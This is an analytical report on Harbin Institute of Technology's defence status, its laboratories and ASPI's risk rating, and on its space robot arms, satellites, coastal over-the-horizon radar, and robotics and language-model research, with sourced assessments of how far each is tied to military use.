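# Harbin Institute of Technology: Space, Robotics, AI and Defence Research

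## The university, its three campuses and its official defence status

Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) is a state engineering university in China. Its main campus is in Harbin, in the country's far north-east, and it has two more in the coastal cities of Weihai and Shenzhen. HIT builds satellites and space robots, publishes widely on artificial intelligence (AI), and trains engineers for China's aircraft, rocket and missile makers. China's official designations are enough to show that HIT does military work. It is much harder to establish whether a given piece of its AI research has ended up in a weapon, and the designations are of little help with that.

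The university began as a railway school. Russia had built the Chinese Eastern Railway across Manchuria under a concession from the Qing dynasty, and the line needed engineers. Bocharova and Krotova (2019), in *The Harbin Polytechnic Institute as a center of Russian science and education*, trace the school's founding in 1920 to the railway's administration, which gave it a building and substantial funds. In return, the school trained staff for the railway, and also for construction projects across Manchuria. In its first year it opened a Department of Railway Construction, which taught subjects such as water supply and drainage, according to Harbin Institute of Technology's *Research* (2025), a short history of its School of Environment.

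After 1949 the new government made Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) a national priority, choosing it in 1951 as one of two model universities for foreign teaching methods and in 1954 as one of the first six universities for key development. HIT openly advertises its military side. The university's *HIT Introduction* (2025) dates its aerospace work back 69 years and lists "national defense" among its strengths, alongside aerospace and engineering innovation. HIT also counts 54 generals and more than 1,000 chief designers in aerospace and defence among its graduates.

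HIT reports to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees China's defence industry through the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND). MIIT runs seven universities with long-standing ties to that industry, which Chinese writers call the Seven Sons of National Defence. Joske (2019) argues in *China Defence Universities Tracker* that "defence universities" describes them better than "civilian" ones. More than 10,000 of their graduates join the defence research sector each year, just under 30% of those who find jobs. The largest employer of HIT graduates in 2018 was Huawei, the telecoms company. The state aircraft maker AVIC was third, CASC, which makes rockets, satellites and long-range missiles, was sixth, and CASIC, which mainly makes missiles, was seventh.

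### Harbin, Weihai and Shenzhen

The Harbin campus is the parent campus and houses the older engineering fields, including mechanics, welding, robotics and astronautics. The Weihai campus, which opened in 1985, developed a marine focus. China Daily lists three master's programmes that it runs independently of Harbin: naval architecture and ocean engineering, marine science, and automotive engineering. "Naval architecture" here means ship design in general, not only warships. The Weihai campus also has what China Daily calls the country's first comprehensive test ground in shallow sea.

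Shenzhen is the youngest campus. The Ministry of Education approved it in 2002 as a graduate school, built jointly by HIT and the city government, and it had around 9,000 full-time students by 2023, according to EyeShenzhen's *Harbin Institute of Technology, Shenzhen* (2023). The first undergraduates arrived in 2016. Its current structure leans heavily towards computing. Harbin Institute of Technology, Shenzhen's 2024 accounts, *2024年度哈尔滨工业大学（深圳）部门决算*, list an international AI research institute and schools of computer science, integrated circuits, robotics and aerospace.

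The university's defence work extends beyond Harbin. In a slide presentation for partners, Harbin Institute of Technology, Shenzhen (2020) named two "national defense" laboratories, one for lasers and one for composites, in a laboratory cluster that it described as spanning two campuses. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), the Canberra think tank that published Joske's report, keeps a single profile for all three campuses in its database of Chinese defence universities, the ASPI tracker. That profile, *Harbin Institute of Technology*, draws on a Shenzhen employment report. Of the 340 Shenzhen graduates who had signed contracts by the end of August 2023, more than 20% went to aerospace and defence organisations.

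### How the state marks defence work

The broadest official mark of defence status is a security credential, which is awarded to a whole institution rather than to a person or project. It has three classes, which Joske equates roughly with top secret, secret and confidential clearances. SASTIND oversees the awards together with the state secrets administration and the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A holder must meet standards for guarding classified work and managing the people who do it. It may then join classified weapons projects up to the level of its credential, and many PLA tender notices require bidders to have one. More than 150 universities had a credential by November 2017, but Joske could find only eight with the top-secret class, including HIT.

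A designated defence research area is narrower, covering one subject at one university, and SASTIND approves it on application. The Chinese term translates as "discipline with national defence characteristics". Approval brings modest funding; one university expected about 7 million yuan for each area in 2018. Universities also treat these areas as a step towards the third mark, a defence laboratory.

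China's most prestigious and best-funded defence laboratories are the national defence science and technology key laboratories, which the PLA and SASTIND supervise jointly. There were 74 of them by 2009, and Joske located 39 in civilian universities. National defence key discipline laboratories rank lower and date from about 2007. The Ministry of Education has its own class of defence laboratories, often identifiable only by the words "B-category". Many top-ranked laboratories have English names that omit "defence" and read simply "national key laboratory", so English names are a poor guide in general.

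### The ten laboratories

ASPI's profile lists ten "major defence laboratories" at HIT, with their names in English and Chinese. The Chinese names can be used to sort the laboratories in a way that the English names cannot.

| Field | Rank, from the Chinese title | "Defence" in ASPI's English title? |
|---|---|---|
| Small spacecraft | Defence key discipline laboratory | Yes |
| Satellite laser links | Defence key discipline laboratory | Yes |
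| Deep-space landing and return | Defence key discipline laboratory | Yes |
| Space structures and their control | Defence key discipline laboratory | Yes |
| Behaviour of materials in space | Defence science and technology key laboratory | Yes |
| Tunable lasers | Defence science and technology key laboratory | No |
| Composites for special environments | Defence science and technology key laboratory | No |
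| Precision hot forming of metals | Defence science and technology key laboratory | No |
| Welding and joining | State key laboratory | No |
| Robotics | State key laboratory | No |

Eight of the ten laboratories are defence laboratories under the names the Chinese state gives them, but only five can be recognised as such from their English titles. The four spacecraft laboratories have the lower rank. The four with the higher rank work on lasers and materials, which is perhaps unexpected given HIT's public image as a space university.

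Unlike the eight laboratories with a defence title, the welding and robotics laboratories are ordinary state key laboratories, a national grade for research of every kind. ASPI added them on its own judgement. HIT has others of that grade which ASPI leaves out. Harbin Institute of Technology's *Labs And Centers* (2025) lists eight, including laboratories for urban and rural water, smart farms, hydropower equipment and space power sources. HIT founded the space power laboratory with a CASC institute, and it is not obvious why robotics belongs on a defence list and space power does not. None of the laboratories with a defence title is on HIT's English list.

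The welding laboratory shows that ASPI's judgement can be sound even when a laboratory's name does not suggest defence work. HIT now calls it the State Key Laboratory of Precision Welding & Joining of Materials and Structures (ASPI still uses the older name). It grew out of China's first undergraduate programme in welding and trains more than 200 master's students and 50 doctoral students a year. HIT refounded it with three industrial partners: Shenyang Liming, an AVIC subsidiary that makes aero-engines; Bohai Shipbuilding Heavy Industry, which belongs to the state shipbuilding group; and Capital Aerospace Machinery, a CASC company that makes rockets.

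HIT openly credits the laboratory with core welding technology and equipment for crewed spaceflight, China's home-built aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, as well as civil airliners, nuclear power stations, railways and integrated circuits. A submarine hull and a reactor vessel both need thick, reliable welds, so it is natural for the laboratory to serve both military and civil projects. The absence of "defence" from a laboratory's title is therefore weak evidence that it does no military work. Because of HIT's description, the military use of this "ordinary" laboratory is better documented than that of several laboratories with "defence" in their names.

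### The money and the 47 fields

The only available figure for HIT's defence research is for 2018, when it accounted for 1.973 billion yuan (about A$400 million), or 52% of the university's research budget. Joske compared this with the science and technology budget of Australia's Department of Defence, which was just under A$469 million.

ASPI's profile attributes the number to "the university's official noticeboard", but Joske's footnote cites an April 2019 post on Netbig, a Chinese education website. The post's title gives HIT's total research spending as 3.76 billion yuan and includes "official notice board" in brackets. The arithmetic is correct, and the share is similar to that of HIT's peers. Joske puts defence at about half of research spending across the Seven Sons and roughly 60% at Beihang University in Beijing. The figure is therefore plausible, but it comes from a second-hand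 copy of a notice, and neither Joske nor ASPI explains what HIT counted as defence research.

No newer figure appears to be public, so any statement that HIT "spends" half its research money on defence relies on data from 2018. ASPI updated its profile in September 2025 and still gave the 2018 figure. HIT published its latest annual budget, *哈尔滨工业大学2026年度部门预算* (2026), in April 2026. The contents page lists four tables (overall income and spending, income, spending, and state appropriations) and has no separate heading for defence research.

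HIT now has ten defence research areas, but ASPI gives two accounts of the number in one profile. In a passage about changes to degree programmes in 2024, ASPI states that HIT cut none of its 47 "defence-labelled fields" and merely regrouped them. ASPI later explains that the figure of 47 belonged to an older system, which combined 23 official defence disciplines with a wider catalogue of degree courses. MIIT and SASTIND phased that system out between 2016 and 2020 and capped each of 53 universities at ten areas.

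The two statements can hardly both be right as they stand, since HIT could not have spared in 2024 categories that had ceased to exist by 2020. The second has better support. Joske's notes cite an HIT announcement that it had received 133 million yuan for 47 defence disciplines under the 2006–2010 five-year plan, which clearly places the figure of 47 in the older period. Some of the same work very probably continues under new headings, and the first passage may be a clumsy way of saying so. Ten is still the figure to use for the present.

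The current figure of ten is also less informative than 47 was. If ten is the limit for every university in the scheme, the figure shows that HIT has reached the limit, but not how far its defence research exceeds that of other universities at the limit. The drop from 47 does not mean that HIT is doing less defence research.

### ASPI's risk rating

ASPI rates HIT "very high" risk, the highest of its four categories. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) describes the method. For each institution, analysts fill in a matrix of factors: how many defence research topics and laboratories it has, how closely it works with the defence industry, which government agency supervises it, and whether it has a record of espionage or other alleged misconduct. They then adjust some ratings case by case. The page does not include the matrix or its weights, but invites readers to write in for more detail. In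 2019 the top category held 92 institutions, including 52 that belonged to the PLA and 20 civilian universities.

Much of the rating repeats the designations above. Supervision by MIIT, the laboratories and the research areas all count towards the score, so the rating is not separate evidence that HIT is a defence university, and citing it alongside the laboratories partly counts the same evidence twice.

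ASPI's sources of income are also a reason for caution. The US State Department helped to fund the tracker's launch in 2019, and Australia's Department of Defence has long provided core funding for ASPI. ASPI now also sells access by licence, which it defends in its *Help & Support* as a way to keep the project sustainable, though it leaves HIT's profile and two others free. These funders and customers have an interest in hearing about risk. Still, the profile gives the laboratories' original Chinese names, and HIT itself confirms several of them, so the core of the profile does not depend on trusting ASPI.

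A more serious objection is that one rating for a whole university is too coarse. HIT's water laboratory, which works on treating sewage and drinking water, gets the same "very high" rating as its laser laboratory. ASPI largely concedes the point. It says the tracker is "not a blacklist" and that, for example, a small college seeking a partner for a summer language course would have less reason to worry about military ties than a large research university.

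Defenders of collaboration also argue that research that ends in published papers is harmless because anyone can read them. Joske answers that foreign partners can misuse training and expertise as well as papers. He seems right about hands-on skills, which are hard to learn from papers. But a rating based on his argument measures the potential for misuse rather than actual cases of it.

After the tracker launched in 2019, some of the Chinese government and university pages it drew on disappeared from the web. ASPI keeps the dead links because a few are the last public evidence for facts such as a university's clearance level. A top-secret credential is among the strongest facts in a profile like HIT's but may be one of the hardest for an outsider to recheck.

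### What a designation proves

HIT's top-secret credential allows it to compete for and carry out classified weapons work. The state set up HIT's defence laboratories to do defence research, and the PLA helps supervise four of them. Neither the credential nor a laboratory's defence status shows what a particular project involves. The term "tunable laser" could apply equally well to a gas sensor, a rangefinder or a weapon. Even HIT's candid account of its welding laboratory identifies only classes of vessel, not a particular submarine, component or year.

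The designations are even less informative about AI, since none of the ten laboratories has AI in its title. ASPI describes the ten current research areas as spanning aerospace vehicle design, propulsion, guidance and control, manufacturing, space structures, and information and cybersecurity, and does not name AI there. Elsewhere in the profile, it lists AI and uncrewed systems among HIT's other areas of defence work, and AI among the new majors through which HIT has broadened its military research since 2019, but it names no AI laboratory or project in either place. The AI centre on HIT's own list is a teaching platform with a planned computing capacity of 100 petaflops at half precision, about what a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The laboratory closest to AI is the robotics laboratory, which studies perception, autonomy and the control of robot behaviour. HIT credits it with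 work for crewed spaceflight, lunar exploration and the servicing of spacecraft in orbit, and does not mention weapons.

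## What its hardware has done: space robots, satellites and coastal radar

The best-documented product of HIT's robotics laboratory is a five-metre arm on the outside of Tiangong, China's space station. It went into orbit in July 2022 on Wentian, one of the station's two experiment modules. South China Morning Post's *Chinese space station's new robotic arm flexes muscles during in-orbit tests* names HIT and the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics as the arm's developers. The station's larger arm came from CASC, the main contractor for China's space programme.

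### The Wentian arm

The arm has seven joints. Six would be enough to put a gripper at any point within reach and at any angle, since a position takes three numbers and an orientation another three. The seventh lets the elbow swing aside while the gripper stays where it is, which helps when a solar panel or an astronaut is in the way.

The arm also has no permanent base, and either end can latch on to fixtures on the station's surface. It walks end over end, latching its free end on to the next fixture before releasing the one behind. In its first tests, in 2022, it crawled over the station this way, docking with and undocking from four fixtures. It also inspected the solar arrays and the external mounting points.

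The survey *Robotic Manipulation and Capture in Space* gives figures for both of the station's arms.

| | Wentian arm | Larger arm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | HIT and the Changchun institute | CASC |
| Length | 5 m | 10.5 m |
| Joints | 7 | 7 |
| Heaviest load | 3 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Top speed with a heavy load | 3 cm per second | 2 cm per second |
| Top speed unloaded | 20 cm per second | 30 cm per second |

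The Wentian arm moves loads at 3 cm per second, so it takes nearly three minutes to move one by the arm's own length. A three-tonne instrument is weightless in orbit but still has its full mass, so the arm has to stop it as gently as it set it moving. The station's larger arm moves whole modules and cargo craft, while the smaller Wentian arm does precise jobs such as installing scientific instruments.

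The two arms can also work as one. Harbin Institute of Technology's *HIT Technology Expedites the Installation of a Suspension System* (2021) describes an adapter that joins them and carries power and data from one to the other. Astronauts Zhai Zhigang and Wang Yaping installed it during a six-and-a-half-hour spacewalk in November 2021, along with a clawed holder that stores it outside the station. HIT and the Changchun institute developed the holder and some of the other parts. HIT puts the joined arms' reach at 14.5 metres, slightly less than their combined length but enough to cover all three modules.

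Astronauts can control the arm from inside the station, and ground staff can control it from Earth. Teleoperation from the ground is harder because the operator sees a delayed picture and each command arrives late. An operator who reacts to old pictures tends to overcorrect. The usual remedy is a computer simulation that responds at once and shows where the arm will be, so that the operator steers the simulated arm and the real one follows.

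Li, Yang and Liu (2022), who all work at HIT's robotics laboratory, write in *China's space robotics for on-orbit servicing* that the station's arms have both teleoperated and automated modes. *Autonomous and Safe Operation Strategy of Macro-micro Manipulator Assembling Payloads* describes an automated task in which the joined arms plug equipment into sockets outside the station. The long swing towards the socket leaves position errors, partly because cabin pressure slightly deforms the module. The system first corrects these errors using images from a camera at the tip of the smaller arm. Force control then lets the arm give way a little on contact while it pushes the payload into the socket.

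"Autonomous" in that title means only that the arm makes the final fit of a known payload into a known socket. It does not decide what to install or why. HIT specialists Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) state in *Development Strategy of Space Robots for Autonomous Repair and Maintenance of Spacecraft* that existing space robots cannot yet work autonomously. In *空间机械臂多模态视觉感知与操作技术综述*, a review in HIT's journal, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), also at HIT, still list limited computing power and scarce data from orbit among the obstacles that HIT's published research on autonomous arms is meant to overcome.

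Zhao and colleagues reported in a paper revised in November 2023 that both space station arms had passed all the orbital tests planned up to then, supported astronauts on spacewalks and installed payloads. The arms had also operated while joined together.

### From Shiyan-7 to Tiangong-2

HIT had two earlier robots in orbit. HIT's *High-End Equipment Manufacturing* (2020) traces them to a team under Hegao Cai, which had built China's first industrial robot in 1985. In 2013 the team produced what HIT calls the country's first space robot. HIT says the technology went into the Shiyan-7 satellite, the Yutu lunar rover and the Tiangong-2 space laboratory, a small crewed forerunner of China's present space station.

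The 2016 Tiangong-2 trial took place in front of astronauts. Its engineers' paper, *Robotic hand-arm system for on-orbit servicing missions in Tiangong-2 Space Laboratory* (2019), describes a light arm with six degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and a hand with fifteen more. One camera covered the whole scene and another was mounted on the hand. The robot turned screws with a hand-held electric tool and plugged in and unplugged electrical connectors, which Zhao and colleagues call a world first in orbit.

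A robot never picks up a tool in quite the same way twice, which makes turning a screw difficult. *Visual Servoing Control Strategy for On-Orbit Servicing of Space Manipulator System* describes a solution used on an arm and hand of the same kind. An astronaut or the scene camera first measured how the tool sat in the hand. The arm then used a camera to compare the tool's position with its target and moved to reduce the difference. In orbit, it loosened screws while staying within the permitted error of 3 millimetres and 2 degrees.

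People were part of the system throughout. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe China's first experiment of this type as cooperation between astronauts and a machine in *Research on space manipulator system man machine cooperation on-orbit operation mode*. Some of these researchers worked at HIT and others at CAST, the CASC academy that builds many of China's spacecraft. This is one concrete link between HIT's robotics and CASC, which also makes missiles, though the joint work was for a crewed laboratory.

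Less is known about Shiyan-7, which China launched on 19 July 2013 with two other satellites, Chuangxin-3 and Shijian-15. The state news agency Xinhua said their purpose was to experiment with "space maintenance technologies". Outsiders had to work out the rest from tracking data, which listed the satellites only as Payloads A, B and C.

Observers probably watched the wrong satellite at first. In August 2013 one of the three came close to Chuangxin-3, then unexpectedly approached Shijian-7, a Chinese satellite launched in 2005, staying about two kilometres away. *Surprise Chinese Satellite Maneuvers Mystify Western Experts*, on the news site SpacePolicyOnline, identified the approaching satellite as Shiyan-7, following the British tracker Bob Christy. Christy guessed that it might be meant for inspection, servicing or use as an anti-satellite weapon. Anonymous US officials claimed that one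 satellite had "grabbed" another as part of a covert weapons programme.

Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024) contradicts that account. It attributes the August approaches to Shijian-15 and finds that Shiyan-7, the satellite with the arm, took no part. The foundation, which studies space security, notes that the public US catalogue has never matched the three names to the three payloads, so its identification is the best available reading of the evidence but not certain.

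On 18 October, Shiyan-7 raised its orbit by a few hundred metres and soon afterwards released a smaller object that flew close to it for several days. On 25 October, US trackers issued identical orbits for the two. *Did China Succeed in Capturing One of Its Own Satellites?* (2013) reported that night that Christy took this to mean the US military believed the two had joined. A day later, new data showed orbits that were identical or very close, and Christy wrote that a capture was "still open to confirmation". Public tracking data still cannot confirm it, because the measurements were too coarse to distinguish an object held by the arm from one flying nearby.

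Li and colleagues, engineers at HIT, write that Shiyan-7 "accurately captured a cooperative object in 2013". They are well placed to know, but the paper they cite dates from 2006, seven years before the launch, so it can describe only the robot's design. The evidence for the capture is therefore their word and tracking data that fit it. The capture probably happened. If it did, Shiyan-7 caught an object it had carried into orbit itself, which is a much easier target than another operator's satellite.

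### Why a repair arm could also disable a satellite

To repair a satellite, a robot has to find it, match its orbit and rotation, cross the last few metres without knocking it away, and take hold. An attacker with a robotic arm would go through the same steps. Once it had hold, an arm that can fit a fuel line could also break an antenna, bend a solar panel or let its host spacecraft drag the satellite into a useless orbit, and breaking parts takes less precision than repairing them.

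China has demonstrated the dragging part, though with a different spacecraft. In January 2022, the satellite Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of geostationary orbit, the high orbit where satellites keep pace with Earth's rotation. This removed a hazard to other satellites. The July 2026 edition of the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* cites the tow as an example of "inspection and repair" systems that could double as weapons. Li and colleagues list Shijian-21 among China's achievements in dealing with debris, but do not credit it to HIT.

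In *The Final Frontier* (2025), the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that Chinese policy erases the line between military and civilian space work, so that robotic arms serve both commercial ends and the PLA's. This is a fair description of the policy, and Zhao and colleagues support it from the Chinese side, writing that China's space robotics mainly serves national needs such as spaceflight and defence. But the USCC's argument applies to Chinese robotic arms in general and does not show that the PLA has used any particular one.

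How real the danger is today depends largely on the target. A hostile satellite is harder to catch than a cooperative one, which holds steady and has markers and a handle for the robot. The hostile satellite lacks these aids, may be tumbling, and may have an owner who moves it away. Zhao and colleagues concede that China has made no major breakthrough in recognising and catching such targets autonomously, which is evidence against treating the arms on Shiyan-7 and Tiangong-2 as ready weapons. The Wentian arm is even less suited to use as a weapon because it is attached to a crewed station and can reach only objects within a few metres.

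The same paper recommends that China develop technology for repair and construction in orbit, and also for "space attack and defence confrontation" (空间攻防对抗), so that space robots can do more for national security. Its corresponding author, Xueai Li, and another of its four authors, Hong Liu, work at HIT's robotics laboratory. The paper also accuses the United States of testing ways to control objects in space under the name of servicing, and American officials say almost exactly the same about China. The recommendation is advice, not a programme, and no source ties it to a weapon that HIT has built. Still, the paper makes it hard to argue that only foreign analysts see a military use for these arms.

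The satellites' activity so far looks more like inspection and servicing than attack. Secure World Foundation describes slow, careful approaches to objects in similar orbits, much like earlier American tests, and finds no strong public evidence that any of the missions tested a weapon. It classes most of them as military or intelligence work and considers surveillance of other satellites a likely purpose. It also notes that a spacecraft able to come close could jam a satellite's radio without touching it, so it would not need the arm. Samson (2026), in *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet*, updated the foundation's account to June 2026 and reached the same conclusion about weapons testing.

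### Satellites and lunar hardware

HIT also builds whole satellites. ASPI credits it with China's first university-built small satellite and the country's first laser link between space and the ground. A laser beam spreads far less than a radio beam, so it can deliver more data for the same power, and an eavesdropper would have to sit almost in its path. Both properties are useful for commercial and military communications, and one of HIT's defence laboratories works on satellite laser links.

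Other projects also train students. HIT students designed the camera on Longjiang-2, a microsatellite that orbited the Moon. HIT says the camera took the first high-resolution picture of the Moon's far side, but that can't be right as stated, because a NASA orbiter had mapped the far side in detail years earlier. In November 2024 a Russian rocket launched AstroFriendship, a CubeSat that HIT developed with Amur State University in Russia's far east. CubeSats are built from standard ten-centimetre cubes, and AstroFriendship has twelve. ASPI counts it as the first microsatellite that Chinese and Russian universities developed together, and reports that over 60% of the participants were undergraduates. The satellite matters more as a sign of HIT's ties with Russia than for its technology.

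The commercial side is newer. In *走进哈尔滨·科技｜攀“高”向“新” 动能强劲*, a survey of Harbin's technology firms in the provincial daily, Li (2026) reports that 工大卫星 (roughly "HIT Satellite"), a company related to the university, successfully launched satellite-internet test craft. Satellite internet is dual-use, but the article's brief mention of the launch does not indicate who the customers will be.

HIT's main contribution on the Moon and Mars has been to rover mobility. A team under Zongquan Deng compiled a database of possible suspension layouts and modelled how wheels sink and slip in loose soil. The team used both in designing the running gear of the two six-wheeled Yutu lunar rovers and China's first Mars rover.

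HIT also contributed to the robotic sampler on Chang'e-6, the mission that brought back the first soil from the Moon's far side in 2024. ASPI records that SASTIND, the defence-industry agency, included this work in its top ten defence science and industry news items of that year. The sampler is not a weapon, but SASTIND is also responsible for China's civil space agency and so has reason to celebrate a lunar success. The listing is good evidence that the Chinese state groups civil space with defence, which means that counting HIT's "defence achievements" from such lists will produce too high a number.

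### The coastal radar at Weihai

HIT's radar work at Weihai has a more direct military use than anything it has put into orbit. Liu Yongtan, a HIT engineer, started the work and led the construction of an experimental station on the coast there in 1989. The station detected ships beyond the horizon the following year. Liu received China's highest science award in January 2019.

The radar gets round a simple geometric limit. Ordinary ship-tracking radars use microwaves, which travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides whatever lies beyond the horizon. The atmosphere bends the beam down a little. With that included, the greatest distance in kilometres is about

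d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. For an antenna at 100 metres and a target at 10 metres, this gives 4.12 × (10 + 3.16), or about 54 km. A taller mast does not help much: doubling the antenna's height to 200 metres extends the range only to 71 km.

Liu's radar instead uses high-frequency radio waves, between 3 and 30 megahertz, with wavelengths of 10 to 100 metres. Because salt water conducts electricity well, a wave travelling along the sea with its electric field vertical drives currents in the water, which keep part of its energy close to the surface. The wave then follows the curve of the sea instead of heading off into space. It weakens faster at higher frequencies and over rough water, and very quickly over dry land, which is why the antennas stand on the shore. Radars of this type can typically detect a large ship at a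 few hundred kilometres, several times the microwave limit.

The radar's long wavelength blurs its picture. A radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the length of the antenna. At 5 megahertz the wavelength is 60 metres, so even a row of antennas 600 metres long produces a beam about a tenth of a radian wide. At a distance of 200 km, that beam covers some 20 km of sea from side to side. Sea waves also send back strong echoes, so the radar has to pick out a ship by the slight change in frequency that its motion causes.

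Oceanographers use the same wave echoes to map currents and sea states. Navies want the radar for early warning of ships, and of aircraft flying too low for a microwave radar to detect. The long waves also weaken one form of stealth, because shaping a hull or airframe to deflect microwaves does much less against waves as long as the craft's own features. But a beam 20 km wide is too coarse to guide a missile to a ship. A commander can use the radar to decide where to send a patrol aircraft or point a satellite, which would then have to supply the exact position.

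## What its published research shows: robot autonomy and language AI

HIT's robots in orbit have worked with astronauts aboard Tiangong-2 or, in the case of the teleoperated Wentian arm, been controlled by operators on the station or on the ground. Much of the university's AI research aims to let robots work without this human help. In December 2025, a group at its Key Laboratory of Autonomous Intelligent Unmanned Systems reviewed progress towards that goal. The laboratory was designated by MIIT and is not among the ten defence laboratories on ASPI's list, although "unmanned systems" can mean military drones as well as civilian robots.

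### How a space arm would work alone

*Review of multimodal visual perception and manipulation technologies for space manipulator* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides space manipulation into perception, planning and control. Most of the methods it surveys come from other institutions, so it is a better guide to what the group thinks is possible than to what HIT has built.

Perception means working out where the target is and which way it faces. This is hard to do with a camera in orbit because direct sunlight overexposes one side of a satellite and leaves the other in deep shadow, while shiny, featureless surfaces give the software few details to track. The review compares five kinds of sensor.

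| Sensor | Range | Frame rate | Accuracy | Power use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | under 100 m | medium | medium | low | low |
| Infrared camera | under 50 m | medium | low | low | medium |
| Laser scanner (lidar) | 0.5–300 m | low | high | high | high |
| Stereo camera | under 100 m | low | medium | low | medium |
| Event camera | under 100 m | high | low | low | high |

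Each pixel in an event camera records only changes in brightness, so the camera works well in glare and fast motion but detects little when the target hardly moves. An ordinary camera has roughly the opposite strengths, so researchers pair the two. The robot then has to align both data streams in time and space, which takes computing power.

A neural network can estimate the target's position and orientation from a single image. Some networks do this directly, but they need very large training sets and perform poorly when something hides part of the target. Others first find known points on the target, such as corners. Distance is also hard to estimate with a single camera, since a small object nearby can look like a large one far away.

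Planning is harder than in a factory, where the arm is bolted to the floor. An arm on a small spacecraft pushes its own base about whenever it moves. Take a craft of 1,000 kg in all, including a 50 kg load at the end of its arm, and ignore the mass of the arm itself. With the thrusters off, the centre of mass of the whole craft stays put. If the arm moves the load 1 metre relative to the body, and the body slides back by x metres, then

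950 × x = 50 × (1 − x)

so x = 0.05. The body shifts 5 cm and the load advances only 95 cm. A planner that ignored this would miss by 5 cm, when the screw-turning robot on Tiangong-2 had a permitted error of 3 millimetres. The body also turns, by an amount that depends on the arm's route as well as its end point.

The Japanese engineer Yoji Umetani and colleagues dealt with this by including conservation of momentum in the equations that convert a desired gripper speed into joint speeds. The conversion changes as the arm moves, so the computer must keep recalculating it. A later method uses an arm's spare joints to cancel the forces on the base, but this limits where the arm can reach.

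Newer planners instead learn through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out movements, receives a score for each and gradually comes to favour those that score well. This method needs no exact model of the craft, but training is slow and engineers struggle to verify that the result is safe. Hu and colleagues compare 11 learning-based planners, nine of which had run only in simulation. Researchers tested the other two on air-bearing tables, where a robot floats on a thin film of air and can drift across a flat surface but cannot move up or down.

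Control matters most at the moment of contact, because a stiff arm tends to knock a floating object away. Impedance control makes the arm behave like a mass on a damped spring:

F = M(a − a₀) + D(v − v₀) + K(x − x₀)

F is the outside force on the gripper. The letters x, v and a stand for its position, velocity and acceleration, and the subscript zero marks the planned values. Engineers set the apparent mass M, damping D and stiffness K in software. If a 50 kg object drifts into the gripper at 3 cm per second, the peak force is the speed times √(50 × K), ignoring damping, the arm's apparent mass and the recoil of the craft. At a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is 30 newtons and the gripper gives way by 1.5 mm. Lowering the stiffness to 200 newtons per metre reduces the force to 3 newtons, but the gripper gives way by 15 mm.

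The right stiffness for a robot arm depends on the task. To catch an object, the arm should be soft along the line of approach and stiffer sideways, so that it stays aligned. To push a plug into a socket, engineers working on China's space station arm made it stiffer along the line of insertion and softer sideways, and ground tests showed that this kept the twisting forces within limits. If a caught satellite is spinning, its momentum passes to the craft that caught it, whose reaction wheels (the flywheels that steer it) can reach their top speed and become useless.

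Hu and colleagues identify mostly practical obstacles. A satellite's computer has tight limits on weight, power and heat, so it cannot run large neural networks quickly. Real images from orbit are scarce, and networks trained on simulated images may fail on real ones. Delays also add up between sensor, planner and arm. If a target tumbles at 5 degrees per second and the system runs half a second late, the gripper is off by 2.5 degrees, more than the 2 degrees allowed on Tiangong-2. The hardware must also survive radiation, temperature swings and tiny meteoroids for years with hardly any maintenance. The group concludes that autonomous servicing in orbit is still immature, which seems credible because little of the work has been tested outside simulation.

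### Modular robots that repair themselves

HIT's robotics laboratory is working on how robots can cope with hardware failure. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-tolerant modular robotic swarm through cooperative reconfiguration for large-scale on-orbit assembly*, propose robots made of modules that can detach and rejoin in a new arrangement. When a joint fails, the robot changes shape so that the broken joint matters less, without needing spare parts.

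The robot first builds a model of itself. Each module senses its neighbours, and the software uses the resulting map to calculate how the whole assembly can move. It then searches for a better shape by particle swarm optimisation, a method in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. Each shape is scored by how well the robot could still handle objects. Finally, the software plans a route from the broken shape to the new one by growing a branching tree of trial moves, avoiding those the joints cannot make, until a branch reaches the new shape.

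According to Harbin Institute of Technology's *HIT team makes new leap in self-repair of space modular robots* (2026), in extreme cases with several failures, the method let the robot tolerate seven times as many faulty joints as a robot that keeps one shape and relies on extra joints. A fixed-shape robot may fail in a confined space however many extra joints it has. The number of faulty joints tolerated may still be small, however, and the university's account doesn't specify the number of modules or whether the "experimental analysis" used physical robots or a simulation.

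There is better evidence that the basic idea works on real machines. *A Fault-Tolerant Approach for Modular Robots through Self-Reconfiguration* (Qi, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of an earlier version on physical modules, which rearranged themselves successfully even though some had locked joints. A robot also needs to join its modules reliably before it can use any of the planning software. Another HIT project, *MRSRS*, produced a connector for modular space robots that carries mechanical load, data and up to 2,400 watts of power, and tolerates poor alignment.

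### Language models and robot "brains"

HIT worked on language processing long before chatbots became common. Li Sheng, a former Communist Party secretary of the university, founded its machine-translation laboratory. A later Harbin group, centred on Ting Liu and Bing Qin, became known for a toolkit that divides Chinese sentences into words and analyses their grammar. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so software has to identify the words before it can do much else.

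The Harbin group also has a joint laboratory with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. The laboratory's best-known product is a set of Chinese versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in blanks in text. In Google's Chinese version, each blank was a single character, which is often easy to guess from the rest of the word. The laboratory blanked out whole words, so the model had to rely more on the meaning of the sentence.

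In Shenzhen, Zhang Min leads a group that works on large language models and has joint laboratories with Huawei, China Telecom and China Merchants Bank. Song (2026) reports in *Ruoyu Technology scientist wins nation's top AI award* that a project under Zhang won a top prize in the 2025 Wu Wenjun awards, which are among China's most prestigious in AI. The project aimed to make a model's conclusions more reliable and easier to check by combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit logical rules.

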